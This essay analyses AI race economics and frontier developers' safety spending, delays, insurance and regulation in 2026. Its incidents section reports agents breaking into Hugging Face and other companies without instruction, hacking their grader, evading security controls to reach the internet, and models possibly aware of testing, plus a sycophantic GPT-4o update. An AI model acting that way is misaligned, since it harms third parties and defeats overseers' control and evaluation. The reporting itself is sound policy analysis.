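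Subsidizing one firm has different effects from subsidizing all of them. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single firm can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This assumes that better performance helps a firm win but does not make the prize larger. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk. In a summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen explains that a small lead can be especially dangerous because the laggard may give up safety to catch up. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, any lead is safer than a tie. The models probably differ because only the winner can cause a disaster in the Armstrong model, while a losing firm can also cause one in the main version of the compute model.

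### Launching before the tests are finished

Many AI products could do serious damage without ending the world, and a firm can withdraw them if they prove dangerous. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each choose between launching such a product immediately and testing it first. Launching immediately reveals whether the product is safe, but if it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm. The firm that launches first keeps a larger share of the market later.

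Suppose both products are either safe or unsafe, with equal probability, and testing would reveal which. An early launch earns $5 million if the product is safe and costs $7 million if it isn't, for an average loss of $1 million. In the second period, safe products earn $5 million each if the firms launched at the same time. If one firm launched earlier, it earns $9 million and the other earns $1 million.

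| | Rival waits | Rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Firm launches early | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |

Each firm does better by launching early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch early and earn $1.5 million instead of the $2.5 million they would have earned if both had waited. If launching first brought no lasting advantage, they would both wait.

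Firms are more likely to launch early when their products use similar technology. If a flaw in one product is little evidence of a flaw in the other, the rival's product may turn out to be unsafe and never reach the market, in which case the firm gains nothing by launching first. If the products are nearly identical, the rival's will be safe whenever the firm's own is, so an early launch takes customers from a real competitor. Choi and colleagues think AI systems have become more alike because developers build so many of them on a few underlying models.

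Similarity can also make firms too cautious. When testing is unreliable and the two products share the same flaws, each firm can learn a great deal by letting the other launch first. Both may then wait even though they would earn more in total if they both launched. As the chance of a dangerous flaw rises, firms go from launching too early to being too cautious. When the chance is high enough, each firm waits for its test results before deciding whether to launch, which is then also best for their combined profits.

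Choi and colleagues suggest making firms liable for enough of the harm that their joint interests match society's, and then reducing the advantage of launching first. They doubt that governments have many ways to reduce that advantage, so they see a case for regulating launches directly. Their results depend on being able to withdraw a dangerous product before it does further harm, so they are of little use for understanding a disaster that leaves nobody able to withdraw anything.

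### Whether rivals can wait for each other

Firms choose only once in the models by Armstrong and by Bueno de Mesquita, but real developers can watch each other and slow down or speed up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than a firm's full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

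Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Racing for a year raises a firm's own profits at a rate a and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate b. If the risk is the same whenever a firm is ahead of safety, what happens depends on how the yearly risk compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a

Suppose, using invented figures, that g is 0.5, a is 40 percent and b is 20 percent. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both firms keep pace with safety research, and by 20 percent if both race. Because racing together adds 10 points of growth, no agreement to keep pace with safety will last if the yearly risk of disaster is below about 10 percent. The upper cutoff applies to a leading firm whose rival races regardless. Slowing down reduces the leader's growth by 20 points, because it loses some of its lead as well as making less progress. If the risk is above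 about 18 percent a year (a continuous rate of 0.2), constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, since the leader would rather slow down even if its rival doesn't.

Between the two cutoffs, joint restraint and constant racing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off if both held back, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to keep both firms racing.

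Restraint becomes harder if firms wait too long. Once their systems are far ahead of safety research, it would need a long pause to catch up, and the firms would face the danger throughout. If the gap is large enough, they prefer to keep developing. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, and so does greater patience, at least when the risk grows with the gap.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes firms more careful, unlike in the models where the shared disaster cancels out. The leading firm can reduce the risk by slowing down, but a firm that can only build AGI or watch a rival build it cannot. Fudenberg and Koh also vary how likely the disaster is, whereas in the other models its severity cancels out.

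Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm's progress stays hidden for six months, until it releases a product. With g at 0.5, the firm could race for those six months and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival found out. Restraint fails below the lower cutoff and lasts above the upper one, however long the delay. Between the two cutoffs, it lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator inside each company, such as METR, which assesses AI models, could shorten the delay.

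This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but that finding concerns a single decision, in which learning that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to undercut it on safety. When firms keep adjusting to each other, the same knowledge discourages them from breaking an agreement, because their rivals can respond. Jensen and colleagues cite a third model, in which publishing capabilities reduces risk except when the race is fierce and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

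UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm convincingly commits to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses similar reasoning to dispute the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain.

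In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms cannot speed up safety research, which advances at the same rate whatever they do. The model therefore covers only one kind of safety investment, delay. A real developer that raced might earn more money for safety research, or its safety researchers might learn most by studying its newest systems. Either would strengthen the case for going faster. The model also leaves out development costs, and including them would make slowing down more attractive.

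### Assumptions nobody has tested

Most of these results depend on a large and lasting reward for being first. RAND, a research organisation, considers it uncertain whether an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance. Rivals might imitate the leader and catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, or AGI might let the leader stay ahead permanently. If rivals can catch up, a developer loses less by coming second. In the Armstrong model, that lowers e, the enmity between teams. In the Toulouse model by Choi and colleagues, it removes the reason to launch early.

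There is a little more evidence about how safety work scales with compute. Jensen and colleagues cite studies in which scores on some AI safety tests improved with compute in the way their equation assumes, though they acknowledge that far less research exists on safety than on performance. Such tests might provide a rough estimate of α, but they are much less informative about θ, because making today's chatbots behave better may be quite different from controlling a system more capable than its developers. The sign of α − θβ could also change as systems improve, so cheaper compute might help for several years and then do harm.

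The models usually assume that firms agree about the risk, but real developers disagree. In Jensen and colleagues' model, one firm believes that safety is harder to achieve than its rival does. Subsidising the more worried firm generally helps when the disagreement is large, but can increase the danger when it is small, because the less worried rival takes more risks to keep up. In Polborn's model, a firm that underestimates the danger would loosen its restrictions further, and its more cautious competitors would follow.

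## What frontier AI developers have spent and delayed

Testing these models of safety investment would require several years of safety budget data from each leading developer. Only scattered figures are public, and nearly all come from the companies themselves. They cover money, staff, computing power and time. The record is most complete for time, because a company that holds back an AI model usually has to explain why.

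### Money and staff

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has enough money to be a test of whether money alone makes a company safe. It disclosed its finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, which describes a draft of the prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, cites $16.8 billion for the third quarter. He writes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $132 billion of it in cash and short-term investments.

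Anthropic's spending on safety is much less clear. The draft put the company's operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a separate figure for safety. The prospectus does include a $200 million commitment to study economic disruption with governments, but that is unlikely to make accidents rarer.

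Even if a company reported its safety spending separately, the figure would be hard to interpret. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably count that work as safety or as product development. Dafoe was worried about safety work that does not help a firm compete, and ordinary accounts would not show that work separately.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's effort in words. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. He gave more detail about staff in a second essay on 30 November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees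 to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.)

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so transferring 100 people moves roughly 2 percent of the company. That percentage understates the transfer, because many employees presumably work in sales, support and other jobs that have little to do with building models. The first group came mainly from the teams that train and run models, so moving them both adds to safety work and slows development. Calculating the share of staff working on safety would also require knowing how many worked on it before the transfer.

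It is harder to find comparable figures for Google and Meta, although both have far larger revenues than Anthropic.

### Computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Both of the team's leaders had just left, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

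Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the company added more, because the 20 percent was based on what it had in 2023. If the total later grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2 percent of it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's research chief reportedly told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to safety. The same percentages of Anthropic's computing bill for 2025 would be about $370 million and $730 million. OpenAI's figure is not comparable to the 20 percent promised in 2023, because that promise was to one team working on one research problem, and the newer figure may cover any work the company regards as safety.

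### Shorter tests and weaker promises

The clearest signs that competition reduced safety come from testing and from companies' written policies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Days might be enough if automated tests had replaced slow manual ones, so the shorter schedule does not prove that OpenAI knew less about its models. But that same month OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything users wrote. A few days earlier, an employee had boasted that it was the company's fastest update ever to its main 4o line.

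Google DeepMind was also slow to document its work that spring, publishing a safety report weeks after it released its flagship model. The first version of the report had little detail.

Anthropic tried to prevent this kind of slippage with its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. It promised to define the fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete pointed out that the promised definition was incomplete. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did say which capabilities would require ASL-4. The current policy did not include the detailed tests meant to give early warning of those capabilities.

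In the same release, Anthropic paid for safety measures it may not have needed. It applied third-level protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. The protections included software that screens conversations for help with biological and other weapons.

Nothing in the dispute over the fourth level shows that a rival caused the change, but two other revisions mention rivals directly. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety requirements, that lets it adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development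 if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Both companies therefore made their caution depend partly on what others do, much as the race models predict. However, a clause that permits weaker safeguards is not evidence that anyone weakened them. In early 2024, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Obsolete's reporter that voluntary policies would work until developers got close to human-level AI, after which competitive pressure would take over. The revisions fit that prediction, but the companies' actions later in 2026 fit it less well.

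### What Anthropic told investors about its rivals

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks. One risk is that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost the company revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post by a programmer critical of Anthropic.

Mowshowitz also writes that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. He adds that Anthropic indicated it would not slow the pace of AI by itself, because it thinks most of the necessary steps would achieve little unless the whole industry took them. In the same document, Anthropic warned that models built by other models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted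 investors to pay for a race towards AI that acts more independently, while admitting that safety might not keep up.

Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits, so the list includes things that may never happen. But some of the figures suggest that Anthropic would lose revenue if it fell behind. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts. Mowshowitz reports that revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which he attributes to several Claude models that users disliked and to a strong competitor from OpenAI. Others attribute the slowdown to the season. If Mowshowitz is right, a weaker product can reduce revenue within months, and delay costs much more than it did for reactor owners, who could sell all the power they produced whatever their rivals did.

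Anthropic would itself bear some of the losses from an unsafe model, which gives it a reason to be careful. It warned that it might discover dangerous capabilities after releasing a model and have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense" (The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). It also told investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). After Three Mile Island, American reactor owners were similarly exposed to the consequences of an accident at any one plant.

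Anthropic's managers may also find it easier than most to ignore impatient shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Cohn, Wardlaw and Nestoriak found fewer injuries after buyouts that relieved managers of short-term pressure, so this independence might help safety, but only if the founders wanted to use it that way.

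### Incidents and delays in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Amodei describes agents sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded their performance.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the break-ins that other developers soon disclosed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company after a mistake in a test's setup gave it internet access. In September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by finding them in a public repository.

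These numbers do not show which company is safest. Anthropic found its incidents by searching a huge number of records, and a company that searched less would find fewer. Rose had the same problem with airlines' self-reported incidents.

OpenAI paused some of its training in response to the Hugging Face breach. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes another OpenAI delay in September, when an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet. Since the breach, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The table lists the main delays. The evidence for almost all of them comes from the companies themselves.

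| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months | Tech Trenches, citing Amodei |
| August | OpenAI | Some training, after the Hugging Face breach | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | Not fixed in advance | Lotz |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | KTVU |
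| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Mathur |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) |

OpenAI probably lost some sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was not out of the market for long. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model. Before Anthropic paused releases, it had already brought out Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

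Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is the best documented case of a rich AI developer giving up time for safety. Amodei (2026) announced the delay, along with proposals for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, revised its training data to improve alignment, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

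The company will try waiting 14 days before it uses any model that advances the frontier to help build more capable ones. Safety and security research are exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Much of this work protects Anthropic as well as the public. Restricted clusters make it harder for hackers to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who copied them would have a product that cost Anthropic billions to develop. The prospectus had already attributed a delay of more than a month to protection against theft. So even a company that cared only about profit might have accepted part of the delay. Alignment work is a better test of whether a company will pay to protect outsiders, but Anthropic has not said how it divided the six weeks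 between alignment and security.

### What six weeks cost

Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models at most, so six weeks would be about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

These comparisons assume that Anthropic makes no progress during the delay, but its smaller-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The computers reserved for the training run can also do other work, such as answering customers' requests. An AI company that postpones a training run can keep selling its existing models, whereas a reactor earns nothing while it is closed for an extra inspection.

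METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October. At that speed, even a company that lost six full weeks to a delay would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it would have at the old pace.

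The estimate is very uncertain. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, which would put the yearly figure between about 1.15 and 2.65 even with six weeks lost. METR estimated that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own use of AI. It also found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Performance on well-specified tasks is also only part of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

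Faster development also makes a given period of testing less effective. If a company tests each model for four weeks and its models start improving twice as much between releases, its testers have the same four weeks to understand twice as large a change. The company could keep its testing schedule, add staff and still fall behind. This is the reason Amodei gives for slowing down as well as investing in prevention.

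Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and will not see the new one. METR's review ended before the training run was due to start. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to trust, since Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and has not promised to publish a log.

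### The rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, a gain of roughly $200 billion at a market value of about $1.3 trillion. There are better explanations for the gain than investors placing that much value on six weeks of safety work, so it is not strong evidence for the optimistic view of competition.

Investors could already have known about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its prospectus five weeks earlier. The share price had also fallen a long way since the first day of trading, when the company was worth $2 trillion, so some recovery would not be surprising. And MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the essay.

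Some investors may have cared about a different passage, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, partly for security, and that Claude had made this quicker. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, and Mynavi News links the fall to that passage. People who sold those shares because Claude could replace the products had a reason to buy Anthropic's. Anthropic's share price therefore shows, at most, that investors' alarm about the delay did not outweigh everything else affecting it.

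### Why the companies slowed down

Wealth made these delays affordable but does not explain their timing or which companies made them. Anthropic had most of its cash by June but began its biggest safety measures in the autumn. OpenAI cut its testing time in 2025 while its revenue was growing quickly. Google, which has much more revenue than either, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts commentary. Google may have spent heavily on safety without delaying anything, but its releases do not suggest that wealth makes a company slow down.

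Fear fits the timing of OpenAI's pauses better, since they followed the Hugging Face breach and the September incident. In his first essay, Amodei gave the breach and the faster pace of AI development as his two reasons for slowing down. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Coal mines also had fewer accidents after a disaster at another mine in the same state.

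Anthropic says that no incident or suspected incident prompted its November delay, which may be true in the narrow sense that nothing had just gone wrong with the next model. But it decided on the delay after Claude had hacked three organisations and after Amodei had written that every developer should act as if it had suffered the Hugging Face breach itself.

Companies may also have been preparing for regulation. Lotz writes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI are growing. A company that expects a law to require certain safeguards loses little by adopting them early, and it can then influence the details of the law. Anthropic describes its measures as first steps towards the law that Amodei proposes. But the incidents that frightened developers also led to the calls for regulation, so the timing of the measures does not show whether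 companies were responding to the incidents or preparing for regulation.

Staff visibly influenced OpenAI, which halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU. Researchers who can build these systems are scarce and can easily find another job. In the second essay, Amodei says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

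But not all employees push for caution. Lotz cites reporting that some people at Anthropic have come to expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control. Amodei has disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

Amodei's story about recruits is part of his case that competition can improve safety. He accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks a company can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible, so that recruits, customers and journalists can press its competitors to copy them. Some evidence supports this. Other leading developers wrote safety policies after Anthropic published its own in 2023, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within a company with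 much the same access as its employees.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that AI companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also objects that a company has to stay near the front to lead a race to the top, which speeds up the race to build superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. He says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. His main example is Mythos, which he says Anthropic held back from February to June, likely losing "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

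Tech Trenches suspects that Anthropic's motive was publicity. It lists warnings about dangerous AI that appeared close to product launches or fundraising, and notes that Anthropic first described the delay to investors as a risk and then, after the listing, to the public as safety leadership. It acknowledges having no proof that anyone planned the timing. Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that almost any essay would appear close to one or the other. The order of events is also some evidence against this motive, because a company that delayed training to attract investors would hardly have first disclosed the delay to them as a risk. Publicity may better explain why Amodei announced the delay again in an essay than why Anthropic delayed training.

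### Do the proposed rules shut out rivals?

Some critics think Anthropic wants rules that its competitors cannot afford. Amodei proposes that outside organisations should test models, regulators should be able to block dangerous ones, and developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only established developers can pay for the lawyers such rules would require, so they would write the rules and exclude everyone else (Freedom Bunker). Tech Trenches makes a similar point about a company that has just raised $81 billion by selling shares.

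Amodei's proposal would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden a small firm that builds products on existing models. The criticism is stronger for a firm trying to catch up, which would face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor. But a 60-day wait might hurt such a firm less than it hurts the leader, because firms behind the leader have longer to catch up if it has to wait before using its best model to build the next one.

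Anthropic's lobbying also fits the theory poorly. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state rules, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

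A company trying to exclude competitors would want demanding rules that only it could afford, and the draft bill was much weaker than the essay. The draft looks more like an attempt to secure light, uniform regulation, which would also save Anthropic money but do little to keep rivals out.

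## Which industrial conditions hold for AI developers

In the older industries, high economic value and competition went with better safety only under certain conditions. Reactor owners fixed faults because a stopped reactor earned nothing and an inspector could keep it closed. Small Texas drillers polluted less once insurers charged them for a poor record. Six conditions recur in these cases. The firm itself loses heavily from an accident, customers or insurers can tell safe firms from unsafe ones, and a regulator sets a minimum standard and inspects. Small accidents give warning of large ones, the same work improves safety and output, and being first does not bring most of the reward.

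Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI, considered most of these conditions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, when the industry was much smaller. They argue that AI companies have the same reasons to be careful as other companies (customers, lawsuits and regulation), but that these appear to be weaker. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her coauthors think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. They mostly assume that companies care only about profit, which they don't believe, in order to examine a bad case.

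### Losing heavily from an accident

Anthropic would have to pay for many accidents itself. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, the company warns in its prospectus that it could lose customers and revenue and have to pay compensation if its models are used harmfully. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has also promised to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit (uncapped indemnities). It has the money to pay, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

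Not all of that money would be available to victims. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the blog thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. If an accident drove customers away, Anthropic would still owe this money, so victims would be competing with its suppliers for payment.

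Insurers who specialise in AI think the biggest developers' potential liabilities run into tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Liability for a bad enough accident could therefore exceed even Anthropic's assets, making the company judgment-proof in Shavell's sense.

The incidents of 2026 have not visibly hurt Anthropic much with investors. After disclosing that Claude had hacked three organisations, the company raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were on sale (Bloomberg Law, *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). They might have paid more without the break-ins, or they may have expected them to be cheap to put right.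 Airline investors also react mildly to most crashes.

### What a catastrophe would cost everyone else

Most of the people harmed by the worst accidents would have no stake in the company. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what society should pay to make such an accident less likely. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person.

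Jones, an economist at Stanford, derives a rule for how much society should spend:

spending on prevention / spending on everything else = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of average consumption. With rough, cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for risk and 180 for the value of life, society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk.

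Jones's main assumptions give a much higher figure, 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade. Jones assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, that money could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it takes the development of AI as given, so it doesn't consider delay as an alternative to spending.

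A company that looked only at its share price would value the same safety far less than the public would. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, so a 1 percent chance of losing everything costs its shareholders $13 billion on average. Removing that risk would be worth $100,000 to each of 340 million Americans, or $34 trillion in total, about 2,600 times as much. Anthropic's 5,300 employees would die too, but counting $100,000 for each adds only about half a billion dollars to the shareholders' $13 billion.

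Anthropic's spending on safety is also small by Jones's standard. The company said that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If its computing bill for the year were $20 billion, all of it for research, 6 percent would be $1.2 billion, while 1 percent of American GDP is about $290 billion. Anthropic shouldn't necessarily spend hundreds of times more, since safety researchers might have no good use for that much money. But if Jones is even roughly right, no company would spend enough just to avoid its own losses.

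### Telling safe developers from unsafe ones

Customers have as much trouble judging an AI model's safety as passengers have judging an airline's maintenance. Askell and colleagues compare AI models to aviation software, which users can't check for themselves. Customers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but waiting wouldn't help if the first serious accident were irreversible.

Even the developer may not know how safe its model is. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models may be aware of being tested, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

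Large business customers can at least run their own tests and negotiate contracts. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic courts them by emphasising safety, though these customers will mainly reward safety that protects them. A bank will pay for an assistant that doesn't leak its data, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger design a virus.

Insurers have begun to judge the safety of AI, as they did with drillers in Texas, but on a tiny scale. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers often test a model in simulations before they offer a policy, which amounts to an informal audit. But if a careful developer paid 2 percent a year for $50 million of cover and a careless one paid 12 percent, as in the earlier example of Texas drillers, the careful developer would save $5 million a year. Anthropic earned that much in about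 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI developers are willing to buy billions of dollars' worth of insurance but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In October 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering using investors' money to pay claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

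Anthropic's prospectus says that a catastrophe may be too large for any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes the company's warning that it may be unable to insure some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all.

Ordinary business insurance does little to distinguish safe AI developers from unsafe ones. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk falls under policies that don't mention AI, so their prices are unlikely to reflect how safe a model is. Many insurers are now preparing to exclude AI. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in general liability policy filings across 49 states. Some policies written specifically for AI exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which might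 rule out most advanced models. An exclusion applies however careful the developer is, so it gives developers no reason to improve safety.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build up the AI insurance market, with the aim of speeding up the adoption of AI. Insurance would also make AI safer if premiums depended on tests that distinguish good models from bad ones.

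A shortage of insurance has one advantage for safety, because a rich company without cover pays for its own accidents and so has a reason to prevent them. Some industry officials want the government to take on part of the liability, which would weaken this incentive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests capping AI companies' liability in return for certified safety practices, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. The public would benefit from this trade only if the certifier could tell a safe developer from an unsafe one, which nobody currently does well.

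### A minimum standard and inspections

Askell and colleagues' account has dated most on regulation, because few rules applied specifically to AI in 2019. The strongest rules are now in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and places extra duties on its developer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model, and ordering a company to restrict or withdraw it.

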